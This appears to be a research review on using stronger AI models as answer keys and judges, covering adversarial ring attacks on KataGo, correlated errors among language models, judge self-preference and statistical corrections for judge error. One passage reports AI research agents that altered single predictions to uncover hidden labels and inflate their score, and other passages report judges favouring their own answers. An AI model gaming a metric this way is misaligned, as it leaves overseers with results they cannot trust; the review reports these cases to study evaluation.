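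| Version of KataGo | Adversary's method | KataGo's search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, practised ring positions | Gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023, practised ring positions | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, more practice | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, final adversary from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
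| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

Even the lowest search setting in the table is above the 64 steps at which Tseng and colleagues consider KataGo superhuman.

The defences worked well against attacks that KataGo had practised. In each of the nine rounds, it learned to beat the previous adversary in more than 95% of games when it used 256 search steps. It then lost to slightly different rings, which people find no harder to deal with than the original. The separately trained adversary in the last row used less than 5% as much computation as the version of KataGo it beat. Searching further ahead did help KataGo, because adversaries then needed more training to beat it.

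The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional neural network with a different kind, a vision transformer. The ring attack still worked, so the convolutional design wasn't the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against a copy of itself may never explore positions that both copies misjudge. Their results date from 2024, so later versions of KataGo may be more robust.

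### Which weaker-only wins the stronger model can verify

The one-way function and Go are nearly opposite cases. With the one-way function, B can't evaluate A's string without *x*, but can do so immediately once A reveals *x*. In Go, KataGo has the whole board as input and still misjudges the position. Searching further ahead is a poor check because the search relies on the same network that misjudges the position, and an amateur who knows the trick would be a better one.

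When only the weaker model is right, the stronger model can confirm the answer if it has a reliable way to test it, as with the value of *x* in an equation, a completed Sudoku grid or a program that can be run on a good set of tests. The weaker model's lower average accuracy then doesn't matter, because the stronger model is relying on the test.

The stronger model can't verify that the weaker one is right when the answer depends on something being absent and there is no practical way to search for it. For example, it can't confirm that a picture has no hidden message or that nobody copied a painting. It could confirm a flaw if someone pointed it out, so rewarding a third model for finding flaws may help. But if only the maker knows where the flaw is, the third model's failure to find one proves little.

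Some answers, such as stock market forecasts, can't be checked when they are given, so the stronger model can judge them only by the weaker model's past record. If the weaker model has done better on similar questions, the stronger one has good reason to defer to it on the next, even though it can't tell whether that particular answer is right.

In the running example, a stronger model that can't tell which answer is right does best by keeping its own, and scores 85. Now suppose that the weaker model can prove three of the five answers that only it gets right, and that no false proof passes the check. A stronger model that switches only when it sees a valid proof scores 88. A perfect chooser would score 90, but the stronger model can't reach that score by checking, because it can't verify the other two answers.

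## How a fallible reference distorts scores and rankings

When a stronger model's answers serve as the key, another model's score is the share of questions on which the two models give the same answer. This score can be lower or higher than the model's accuracy, because the model loses credit for a right answer when the stronger model got the question wrong, and gets credit for a wrong answer when both made the same mistake.

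In the running example, the weaker model loses five marks for the questions that only it gets right. If it also shares the stronger model's wrong answer on six of the ten questions that both miss, it gains six marks and scores 76 instead of 75. In general,

agreement = accuracy − questions only this model got right + shared wrong answers.

The score of 76 is close to the true 75 only because two larger errors nearly cancel.

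### When the errors are unrelated

Suppose each question has *K* options, the reference answers a share r_ref of the questions correctly, and the model under test answers a share *m* correctly. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the model is equally likely to miss a question whether or not the reference does, and that a wrong answer is equally likely to be any of the wrong options.

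The two agree when both are right, which happens on r_ref × *m* of the questions. They also agree when both are wrong and pick the same wrong option. Both are wrong on (1 − r_ref)(1 − *m*) of the questions, and the model then has one chance in *K* − 1 of matching the reference's wrong option. Adding the two gives

agreement = r_ref·*m* + (1 − r_ref)(1 − *m*)/(*K* − 1).

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses an expression of the same form to calculate how often two unrelated models would agree by chance. The table applies it to four-option questions and a reference that is right 90% of the time.

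| True accuracy | Agreement with the reference |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90.0% |
| 90% | 81.3% |
| 85% | 77.0% |
| 75% | 68.3% |
| 25% (guessing) | 25.0% |

A perfect model scores only r_ref, here 90%. The reference would score 100% against its own answers, so it would appear to beat a perfect model by ten points.

The order of the models is still correct, though. If one model is more accurate than another by *d*, its agreement is higher by

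*d* × (*K*·r_ref − 1)/(*K* − 1),

which is positive whenever r_ref is above 1/*K*, the accuracy of guessing. With the 90% reference, a true gap of 10 points shrinks to about 8.7. With a reference that is right only half the time, it shrinks to 3.3, and an evaluator would need roughly nine times as many questions to detect it.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the answers of each company's most accurate model on Stanford's Helm leaderboard as a key for scoring the other models. Each key raised the scores of models less accurate than itself and lowered the scores of more accurate ones. The formula implies that if errors were independent, agreement would understate the accuracy of every model that does better than guessing. The models with raised scores must therefore have shared many of the key's mistakes.

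### How a ranking can reverse

When models share some of the reference's errors, the reference can rank two models in the wrong order even if it is better than both. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the reference gets 900 right.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right, of the 900 the reference got right | 800 | 845 |
| Right, of the 100 the reference got wrong | 80 | 5 |
| Same wrong answer as the reference | 5 | 85 |
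| True score | 88.0% | 85.0% |
| Agreement with the reference | 80.5% | 93.0% |

Model X is three points more accurate than Model Y but scores 12.5 points lower against the reference. It loses 80 marks for correct answers where the reference is wrong and gains only five for making the same mistakes as the reference. Model Y loses five marks and gains 85 in the same ways.

Shared mistakes account for most of the false gap, but the ranking would still be reversed if the evaluator gave no credit for them. Model Y would lead 84.5% to 80.0%, because most of Model X's advantage is on the 100 questions where the key is wrong.

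If both models' errors were independent of the reference's and the questions had four options, Model X would score 79.6% and Model Y 77.0%. Model X's actual score is close to 79.6%. The reversal therefore comes mainly from Model Y, whose errors are unusually similar to the reference's.

A larger test using the same procedure would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench. Accounting for the judge's biases, such as its preference for models from its own company, substantially changed the estimates of how good each model was. More comparisons of the same kind would not have removed the distortion.

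According to *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), Dorner and colleagues proved in 2025 that a judge can reverse the ranking of models if its bias differs between them. Corrections can fail for the same reason. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying one shared correction to several models can itself make a worse model appear better.

### How much real models' errors overlap

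Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 71 models on Helm, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if each had picked one of the three wrong options at random. For 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% at random. Some of the excess probably comes from questions where one wrong option is especially plausible. The key is still unfair on those questions, because a model that picks the same wrong option as the reference gets an undeserved mark.

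Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, as did models with the same basic design. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues found no public statement of a connection between the two models.

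These figures count only questions that both models got wrong, so they can't show by themselves how far a key distorts scores. That also depends on how often the two models are wrong together. Goel and colleagues combine both in one measure of similarity. It works like Cohen's kappa, but defines chance agreement as the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared. It also uses the probabilities that models assign to each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as fairly similar.

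Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other. Harder questions were only slightly more likely to produce similar answers, so question difficulty explains little of the trend.

They also found a reversed ranking with real models. Qwen2.5-72B judged written answers to MMLU-Pro questions using only its own knowledge. It marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its own family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. When the same two models answered in multiple-choice form, which allows exact marking, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. Part of the difference may come from the change of format.

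The pattern extended beyond one model family. Goel and colleagues found that, across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own. This association remained for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. Choosing a judge from a different company therefore avoids self-preference in the narrow sense, but the judge may still favor answers similar to its own.

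### Newer models and other tasks

Leading models still seem to share many of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark for AI judges. Each model picked the better answer in 91% to 93% of the pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they err on exactly the same pairs. The average was 0.20 for five much less accurate open models.

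This matters for anyone who treats agreement between several models as confirmation. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much information as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. For the three leading models, this is 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or 1.4. A majority vote of the three was right on 93.3% of the pairs, hardly more than their average of 92%.

Leading models shared far fewer errors with open models, with an average correlation of 0.07. A weaker judge can therefore add evidence that another leading model would not, but it also makes more errors. A panel of six leading and five open models was right on 91.5% of the RewardBench pairs, below the three leading models from different companies.

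Wrong labels in the test could explain part of the high correlation. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong and all three judges get those pairs right. The test would then count all three as wrong on those pairs. If each judge also made mistakes on another 4% of pairs, the measured correlation would be about 0.48 even if those real mistakes were unrelated.

Hossain and colleagues checked the effect of bad labels by flipping up to 10% of them at random, and the correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But those figures are for ten open-model judges that were wrong on more than a third of the pairs. A few bad labels matter much more for judges that are wrong on only 8%.

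*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gives better evidence that shared errors don't come only from wrong official answers, though for smaller models. The study had 15 of these models estimate quantities and compared their average errors on each question. The correlation between two models averaged 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the influence of extreme questions. An audit flagged 5.5% of the official answers as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the shared errors by only about 5%.

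*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Unexpected events account for some of the models' correlation, because they make every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human figures come from earlier research, so the humans and the models may not have faced equally unpredictable events.

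A different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested Jev, which it classes as a decision model rather than an LLM. LLM judges repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even at high effort.

By contrast, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.12) between Claude's and Gemini's deviations across 62 tasks, while the correlation among a group of other models averaged 0.90. The paper measured how far responses deviated from a standard rather than whether answers were wrong, so its result isn't directly comparable. Still, it suggests that two leading models can have quite different weaknesses, and that an evaluator should measure the overlap instead of assuming it.

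Overlapping errors can also make a ranking look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues compared two sets of answers using ten open-model judges and many samples of 100 questions. In one category, the difference was statistically significant in 79% of samples when they counted each sample's 1,000 votes as separate evidence, but in only 52% when they treated each question as one piece of evidence. The conclusion was correct in this case, but counting every vote separately would also exaggerate the certainty of a wrong one.

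### Model judges and medical specialists

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether leading models rank medical answers as specialists do. It used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, with answers from OpenEvidence, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. In a blind comparison, 149 physicians judged pairs of answers in their own specialties on accuracy, clinical usefulness, completeness, quality of sources and ease of verification, and ranked OpenEvidence first on all five.

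Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 then judged the same pairs. They generally agreed with the physicians about the best system, but not about the order of the others. The study compared the rankings using Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs.

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Averaged over the five qualities, it was 0.467 for Gemini, 0.267 for Claude and −0.200 for GPT-5.5. Combining the three judges gave −0.067, which is worse than Gemini or Claude alone.

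GPT-5.5 and the panel did not always agree with the physicians that the OpenEvidence tool was best. Four systems form six pairs, three of which include this tool, so a judge that ranked it first would agree with the physicians on at least half the pairs and could not have a negative tau. GPT-5.5 and the panel each had a negative tau on at least one quality, so they must have ranked another system first there. GPT-5.5 strongly preferred its own answers, which the physicians rated lowest on all five qualities.

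Some of the disagreement lower in the ranking means little, because the physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equally on accuracy, and swapping two neighbours in a ranking of four changes tau by about 0.33. The physicians' verdicts are also an imperfect reference, since two physicians who judged the same pair agreed only 74% to 77% of the time.

OpenEvidence also had a stake in the outcome. It supplied the questions and sent out the surveys, and about half of the physicians had accounts with it. The main result still held among physicians without accounts and on questions from HealthBench, a separate benchmark. OpenEvidence's involvement is a reason for caution about the size of its tool's lead, but it doesn't explain why the model judges ranked the other three systems so differently.

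### A small model that gave better labels than GPT-4

A stronger model can also be a worse reference for training. Developers train chat models on preference labels, which record which of two answers is better. *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2025) compares copies of the same 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on labels from different sources.

| Source of the labels | Score of the model trained on them |
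|---|---|
| OPT-125M (125 million parameters) | 4.84 |
| OPT-1.3B | 4.78 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.91 |
| GPT-4 | 4.52 |
| People | 4.63 |

GPT-4 probably came last because it had only a prompt, while the three smaller labelling models had first been trained on human labels from the same dataset. On this task, training on relevant examples mattered more than general ability, and size made little difference among the trained models.

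The scores also depend on a fallible reference, because they came from another AI model trained to rate answers. If that model's ratings were biased toward the same features as OPT-125M's labels, they would exaggerate the advantage of those labels. Tao and Li report consistent results with other rating models, so a bias peculiar to one model is less likely, but all of them could share the same bias.

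### Ranking chess champions with a weaker player

Chess researchers had a similar argument. In 2006, Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko ranked world champions by comparing their moves with those chosen by the chess program Crafty. Crafty was rated lower than many of the champions, so critics doubted that it could be used to rank them.

Guid and Bratko replied in 2008, with Aritz Pérez, that a stronger program or a deeper search would probably not change the order of players whose scores clearly differed. The agreement formula predicts this, because the reference only has to do better than chance to rank players correctly, even if it is weaker than they are. But the formula assumes that the reference's errors are unrelated to the players' errors, so a champion whose play resembled Crafty's, including its mistakes, could still have ranked too high.

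### The stronger model as a ceiling

The best-known use of a stronger model's score as a ceiling comes from research on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels and becomes more accurate than the weaker model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, introduced this setup as a stand-in for a future in which people may have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

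The experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
2. Have the small model label new examples, mistakes included, and train a large model on those labels. The large model's accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is then

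PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak).

If the small model scores 60%, and the large model scores 70% when trained on the small model's labels and 80% when trained on correct labels, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the large model trained on the small model's labels did no better than the small model, and 1 means it did as well as if it had been trained on correct labels.

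Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest student trained by the smallest teacher had a median performance gap recovered (PGR) of about 0.25. This rose to nearly 0.8 when training reinforced the student's own confident answers. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, ordinary training usually gave a PGR of only about 0.1. Larger students also copied fewer of their teacher's mistakes, which helps explain how they could outperform it.

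In 2026, Anthropic returned to the problem with AI agents doing the research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. On a set of chat preferences, two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours.

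Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Wen and colleagues tried another of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable model, and gained 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

The PGR of 0.97 means that the student came close to a copy trained on correct labels, not that it was right 97% of the time, since that copy makes mistakes too. The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and see the PGR each time, so they could select methods that happened to suit the test questions. Some also changed single predictions to see whether the PGR rose, which revealed the correct labels. Anthropic says that it detected and disqualified such entries.

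### What a score above 1 means

The PGR can exceed 1, which happens when a student trained on the weaker model's labels beats the copy trained on correct ones. The ceiling is therefore the result of training one model in one particular way, not a true limit. A student may pass it by luck, because its training method was better, or because it learned something from the weaker model's labels that the ceiling model didn't.

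In the running example, treating the stronger model's 85 as the ceiling gives the perfect chooser a PGR of (90 − 75) ÷ (85 − 75), or 1.5. Goel and colleagues found a similar gap in real data. They averaged results over 15 tasks and 12 pairs of models, and the PGR in the table is calculated from those averages.

| Model | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on correct labels | 79.2% | 0 |
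| Large model trained on the small model's labels | 82.5% | 0.46 |
| Large model trained on correct labels (the usual ceiling) | 86.3% | 1 |
| Perfect chooser between the small model and the usual ceiling | 89.2% | 1.41 |

On about 2.9% of the questions, the small model was right and the ceiling model, a copy of the large model trained on correct labels, was wrong. The large model trained on the small model's labels got 42.2% of these questions right. Goel and colleagues conclude that the small model must have passed on knowledge that the ceiling model lacked.

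That conclusion is too strong. Burns and colleagues turned each task into a choice between two answers, so a model that guessed would get about half of those questions right without having learned anything from the small model. Training a second copy of the large model on correct labels, from a different random starting point, would show how many of them it gets right by chance.

Extreme PGRs can have a simpler cause, which is a small gap between the teacher and the ceiling. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports PGRs from −13.2 to 15.4. Even if the student with the highest PGR had gained ten points over its teacher, the ceiling would have been only 0.65 points above the teacher. Dividing by such a small gap gives a very large positive or negative PGR even when the student's gain or loss is ordinary. The paper also reports the student's gain over its teacher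 in percentage points, which doesn't depend on the ceiling.

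## How to use a stronger model as a reference despite its errors

An evaluator who knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake can still get an accurate score from it. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to LLM judges.

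### Correcting for known error rates

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones, so it accepts the other 30% of wrong answers. If a model is right on a share *θ* of questions, the judge's pass rate is

pass rate = 0.90*θ* + 0.30(1 − *θ*).

Solving for *θ* gives the correction:

*θ* = (pass rate + rejection rate − 1) ÷ (acceptance rate + rejection rate − 1).

If the judge passes 72% of the model's answers, the true share of correct answers is (0.72 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.42 ÷ 0.60, or 70%.

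Without the correction, this judge overrates models that are right less than 75% of the time and underrates better ones. It would pass 60% of the answers from a model that is right 50% of the time and 87% from a model that is right 95% of the time, so a true gap of 45 points would look like 27.

To measure the two rates, people have to mark some answers that the judge has also marked, and a small sample makes the result uncertain. Suppose they mark 100 right and 100 wrong answers. Lee and colleagues' formula then gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8 points either side of 70%, however many other answers the judge marks. If people had ignored the judge and marked 200 randomly chosen answers from the model, the interval would be about 6 points either side, so using this judge makes the estimate less precise.

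Lee and colleagues calculate when the correction does better than human marking alone. A judge that is equally good at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones has to do each at least 85% of the time, and even then it helps only with models of middling accuracy. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, none of the seven judges they tested was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was already good enough.

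### Why each model needs its own error rates

The correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates for every model. Suppose one model is right 70% of the time, and the judge accepts only 80% of its right answers, along with the usual 30% of its wrong ones. The judge then accepts 0.80 × 70% + 0.30 × 30% = 65% of the model's answers, and the formula converts this to (0.65 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ 0.60, or 58%. A worse model that is right 65% of the time, and whose right answers the judge accepts at the usual 90% rate, would get an accurate score of 65% and rank higher.

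Weaker-only wins cause this problem. A judge is more likely to reject a right answer when it can't solve the question itself, so it accepts a smaller share of right answers from a model that does well on such questions. In the earlier reversed-ranking example, the reference accepted 91% of Model X's right answers and 99% of Model Y's. It rejected 96% of Model X's wrong answers but 43% of Model Y's. Correcting Model Y's score with Model X's rates would give 102%.

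Fiedler warned that a shared correction can put the worse model ahead, and found an example on the biology questions in MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on these questions. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's marks, uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
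| Corrected with the same rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with separate rates for each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |

The shared correction made the error larger, and its confidence intervals still excluded zero, so the wrong conclusion looked certain. Using separate rates removed that false certainty, but the estimate was too imprecise to use. With Mistral Large as the judge, the confidence interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

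The errors are so large because the formula divides by *J*, the acceptance rate plus the rejection rate minus 1. In the example above, *J* is 0.60, so the 7 points missing from the pass rate become 11.7 points in the corrected score. If *J* were 0.20, the same 7 points would become 35. Mistral Large had a *J* of only 0.09 on Gemma's biology answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and the difference between the two values. A shared correction can still mislead when that difference is small. On mathematics questions, where the difference wasn't statistically significant, the shared correction gave Qwen a false lead of 6 to 9 points when the two models were almost equal.

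Measuring the rates separately for two models doubles the labelling. A new judge prompt also requires new rates, but the evaluator can measure them by rerunning the judge on answers people have already marked. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 mostly older models with five judge prompts and found that the best prompt depended heavily on the model.

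### Combining a few true labels with many model labels

Rogan and Gladen's formula uses the human labels only to learn about the judge. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, also uses them as direct evidence about the model under test. The estimate is

judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers + (true accuracy on the labelled answers − judge's pass rate on the labelled answers).

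Suppose the judge passes 72% of 10,000 answers. Experts label another 200, picked at random, and find 144 right (72%), while the judge passes 150 of the same 200 (75%). The judge's pass rate is 3 points too high on this sample, so the estimated accuracy is 72 − 3 = 69%.

A refinement called PPI++ relies on the judge only as far as its marks follow the true ones:

estimate = true accuracy on the labelled answers + *λ* × (judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers − judge's pass rate on the labelled answers).

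Setting *λ* to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The best value here is about 0.6, which gives 72 + 0.6 × (72 − 75) = 70.2%. The judge's marks show that the labelled sample was slightly easier than the rest. If the judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones, as before, the 200 labels give about as precise an estimate as 320 would without a judge.

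With the best *λ*, the method is never less precise than the human labels alone, so it avoids the main weakness of Rogan and Gladen's formula. It also did better in Fiedler's biology test, where it was the only method to put Gemma ahead. But it estimated Gemma's lead at 13 to 15 points when the true lead was 4.8, and most of its intervals excluded the true value.

The labelled answers must be a random sample of the answers under test. Suppose an evaluator reuses old labels from questions on which the model was right 75% of the time, but the model is right on only 50% of the new questions. With the same judge, the original method would give an estimate of 60%. Lee and colleagues point out that Rogan and Gladen's formula would still give 50% if the judge's two rates had not changed.

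Most versions also assume that earlier votes don't affect which models people compare next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings where they do.

### How many labels a judge can save

A judge can save only so much labelling if it is no better than the model it evaluates. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that *n* true labels combined with any number of judge's marks are worth at most

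*n* ÷ (1 − *ρ*²)

labels without the judge, where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. They then prove that *ρ*² is at most 1/2 if the judge's marks are correct at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers are. The labels are then worth at most twice as much, so the judge can't cut the number needed by more than half.

The theorem assumes that every answer is marked either right or wrong, that the labelled answers are a random sample, and that the method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are correct on average. It also assumes that the method doesn't use the content of the questions to predict where the judge will fail.

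A judge that is usually correct may still save little labeling. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right. A judge that accepted every answer would be correct 90% of the time but provide no information. A more realistic judge might also be correct 90% of the time, rejecting 50 right answers and accepting 50 wrong ones. Half of its rejections would be mistakes, and 100 true labels combined with its verdicts would be worth only about 125 true labels alone. If a judge with the same accuracy instead caught all 100 wrong answers and rejected 100 right ones, the 100 true labels would be worth 180.

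The limit matters most for new models, because existing judges may be no better than the models they grade. We can see the effect in the running example by using each model's answers as the key for grading the other. We assume again that the two models give the same wrong answer on six of the ten questions both miss.

| Key | Model under test | Accuracy of the model under test | Share of marks that are correct | Worth of 100 true labels |
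|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | Stronger model | 85% | 79% | 114 |
| Stronger model | Weaker model | 75% | 89% | 198 |

In the second row, the marks are correct more often than the model under test is, so the theorem doesn't apply. A stronger judge can exceed a factor of two, although this one falls just short. For prediction-powered inference, Dorner and colleagues show that the limit is 2/*ε* if the judge makes *ε* times as many errors as the model, so a judge with half as many errors could make each label worth up to four.

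In the MMLU tests with right-or-wrong marks, gains exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. A judge can also exceed this limit when judging is much easier than answering, for example because it can run the program it is marking.

Dorner and colleagues also show that if a judge is correct 90% of the time on both models and we know nothing more about its errors, the true gap between the models must exceed 20 points to rule out a reversed ranking.

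### Limiting the judge's possible error rates

The theorem covers only unbiased methods. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) propose constrained maximum likelihood estimation, which accepts a small bias in return for estimates that vary less from sample to sample. It finds the error rates that best explain all the labels while keeping the judge's rates within plausible limits.

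We can apply it to the 200 labelled answers from before. The experts found 56 wrong answers, and suppose the judge rejected 36 of these and accepted 20. It must then have rejected 14 of the 144 right answers, since it passed 150 in all. Let *F* be the share of the model's answers that are wrong, *t* the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, and *u* the share of right answers that it rejects. The method has three steps:

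1. Use the labelled answers to calculate a range that contains each of the judge's rates with 75% probability. Here, *t* is between about 57% and 71%, and *u* is between about 7% and 13%.
2. Write down how probable all the observed marks are for any values of *F*, *t* and *u*. The judge rejects a share *m* = *Ft* + (1 − *F*)*u* of all answers, and it rejected 2,800 of the 10,000 unlabelled ones, so the logarithm of the probability is, apart from a constant, 36 log(*Ft*) + 20 log(*F*(1 − *t*)) + 14 log((1 − *F*)*u*) + 130 log((1 − *F*)(1 − *u*)) + 2,800 log *m* + 7,200 log(1 − *m*).
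3. Find the values that make this as large as possible while *t* and *u* stay within their ranges.

The result is *F* = 29.7%, so the model is right on 70.3% of questions. The best values of *t* and *u* fall inside their ranges, so the limits don't affect this result. The limits matter more when there are few labels, because without them the best fit might require implausible error rates.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies. It reduced the mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true value, by up to about 9%. Grouping answers by the judge's confidence and applying the method to each group separately reduced the error by up to about 30%. These gains are roughly what 10% and 40% more labels would provide, respectively. They were largest when labels were scarce. The main tests used small or old models.

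Wrong limits on the judge's rates can cause bias, and if an evaluator fixes the rates at wrong values, adding more data won't remove it. When failures are rare, an error in *u* causes more bias than an equal error in *t*. At a 10% failure rate, it causes nine times as much. Calculating the limits from the labels reduces this risk, but the paper's proofs cover only fixed values.

### Auditing disagreements

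The methods so far mostly choose at random which answers to label. An evaluator comparing two models can learn more from the questions where their answers differ, because identical answers add equally to both scores.

Suppose the running example has 1,000 questions instead of 100. The two models give the same answer to 760 questions and different answers to the other 240. Of the 760 shared answers, 700 are right and 60 are wrong. The evaluator knows only which answers match, so they label random samples of 120 disagreements and 80 agreements. The table shows a typical result.

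| | Questions | Labelled | Both right | Only stronger right | Only weaker right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers differ | 240 | 120 | 0 | 75 | 25 | 20 |
| Answers match | 760 | 80 | 74 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The stronger model was right on 50 more of the 120 labelled disagreements than the weaker one. Disagreements make up 24% of the questions, so the stronger model's estimated lead in accuracy is 0.24 × 50/120, or 10 percentage points. The standard error is about 1.3 points, compared with 3.7 if the evaluator had labelled 120 questions chosen at random from the whole set.

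An evaluator can't measure either model's accuracy from the disagreements alone, because the models sometimes give the same wrong answer. Assuming that all 760 matching answers were right would put the models at 91% and 81% instead of 85% and 75%. The sample of 80 matching answers corrects this, since it suggests that about 7.5% of the matching answers are wrong. Even if all 80 had been right, as many as 28 of the 760 could plausibly have been wrong.

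Each group must also be weighted in proportion to its size, as in the grouped version of the method by Shen and colleagues. Pooling the 200 labels without this weighting would score the stronger model at 75% and the weaker one at 50%, a gap of 25 points.

The evaluator should settle each question with a test or a formal proof where possible. An expert should judge the rest without knowing which model gave which answer, and must be able to reject both answers or the question itself.

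An audit also provides questions for measuring the recognition and wrong-switch rates, in this case 25 that only the weaker model answered correctly and 75 that only the stronger model did. A recognition rate of 60% measured on only 25 questions would have a standard error of about 10 points.

An audit mainly requires expert time. In *FrontierFinance*, Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026) report that experts took more than 2.5 hours to grade each financial model in their benchmark. At that rate, auditing 200 such tasks would take at least 500 hours, and more if experts have to grade two different answers for some tasks.

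### Rubrics

A rubric lists the criteria for grading an answer and how many points each part is worth. It can give a judge some of an expert's knowledge, as the expert-written answers did in *No Free Labels*. The FrontierFinance rubrics have 5 to 11 categories and up to 140 criteria, and they deduct more for mistakes that would take longer to fix. They also reject unusable work at the start, such as a spreadsheet with fixed numbers and no formulas.

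Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for the benchmark's spreadsheets had a correlation of 0.62 with the human experts' scores when it used these rubrics and 0.20 when it didn't. The alternative to the rubrics was a rough 0–100 guideline written by someone without financial expertise, so the extra detail may not be the only reason for the gain. The comparison with human experts covered only ten of the 25 tasks.

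Even with a rubric, the judge consistently scored AI-generated work higher than the experts did. A correlation doesn't reveal this error, because it would stay the same if the judge added 20 points to every score. Krumdick and colleagues also found strong evidence that Sonnet favoured its own work, and they left Sonnet out of one of their comparisons. So an evaluator who uses a rubric still needs some human scores to find out how much the judge inflates its scores.

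### Checks that overrule the judge

A deterministic check follows a fixed rule, so persuasive wording can't change its result. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys judges that run explicit checks before reaching a verdict, instead of only reading the answer and the material they receive. But a judge may still misread or ignore the result of a check.

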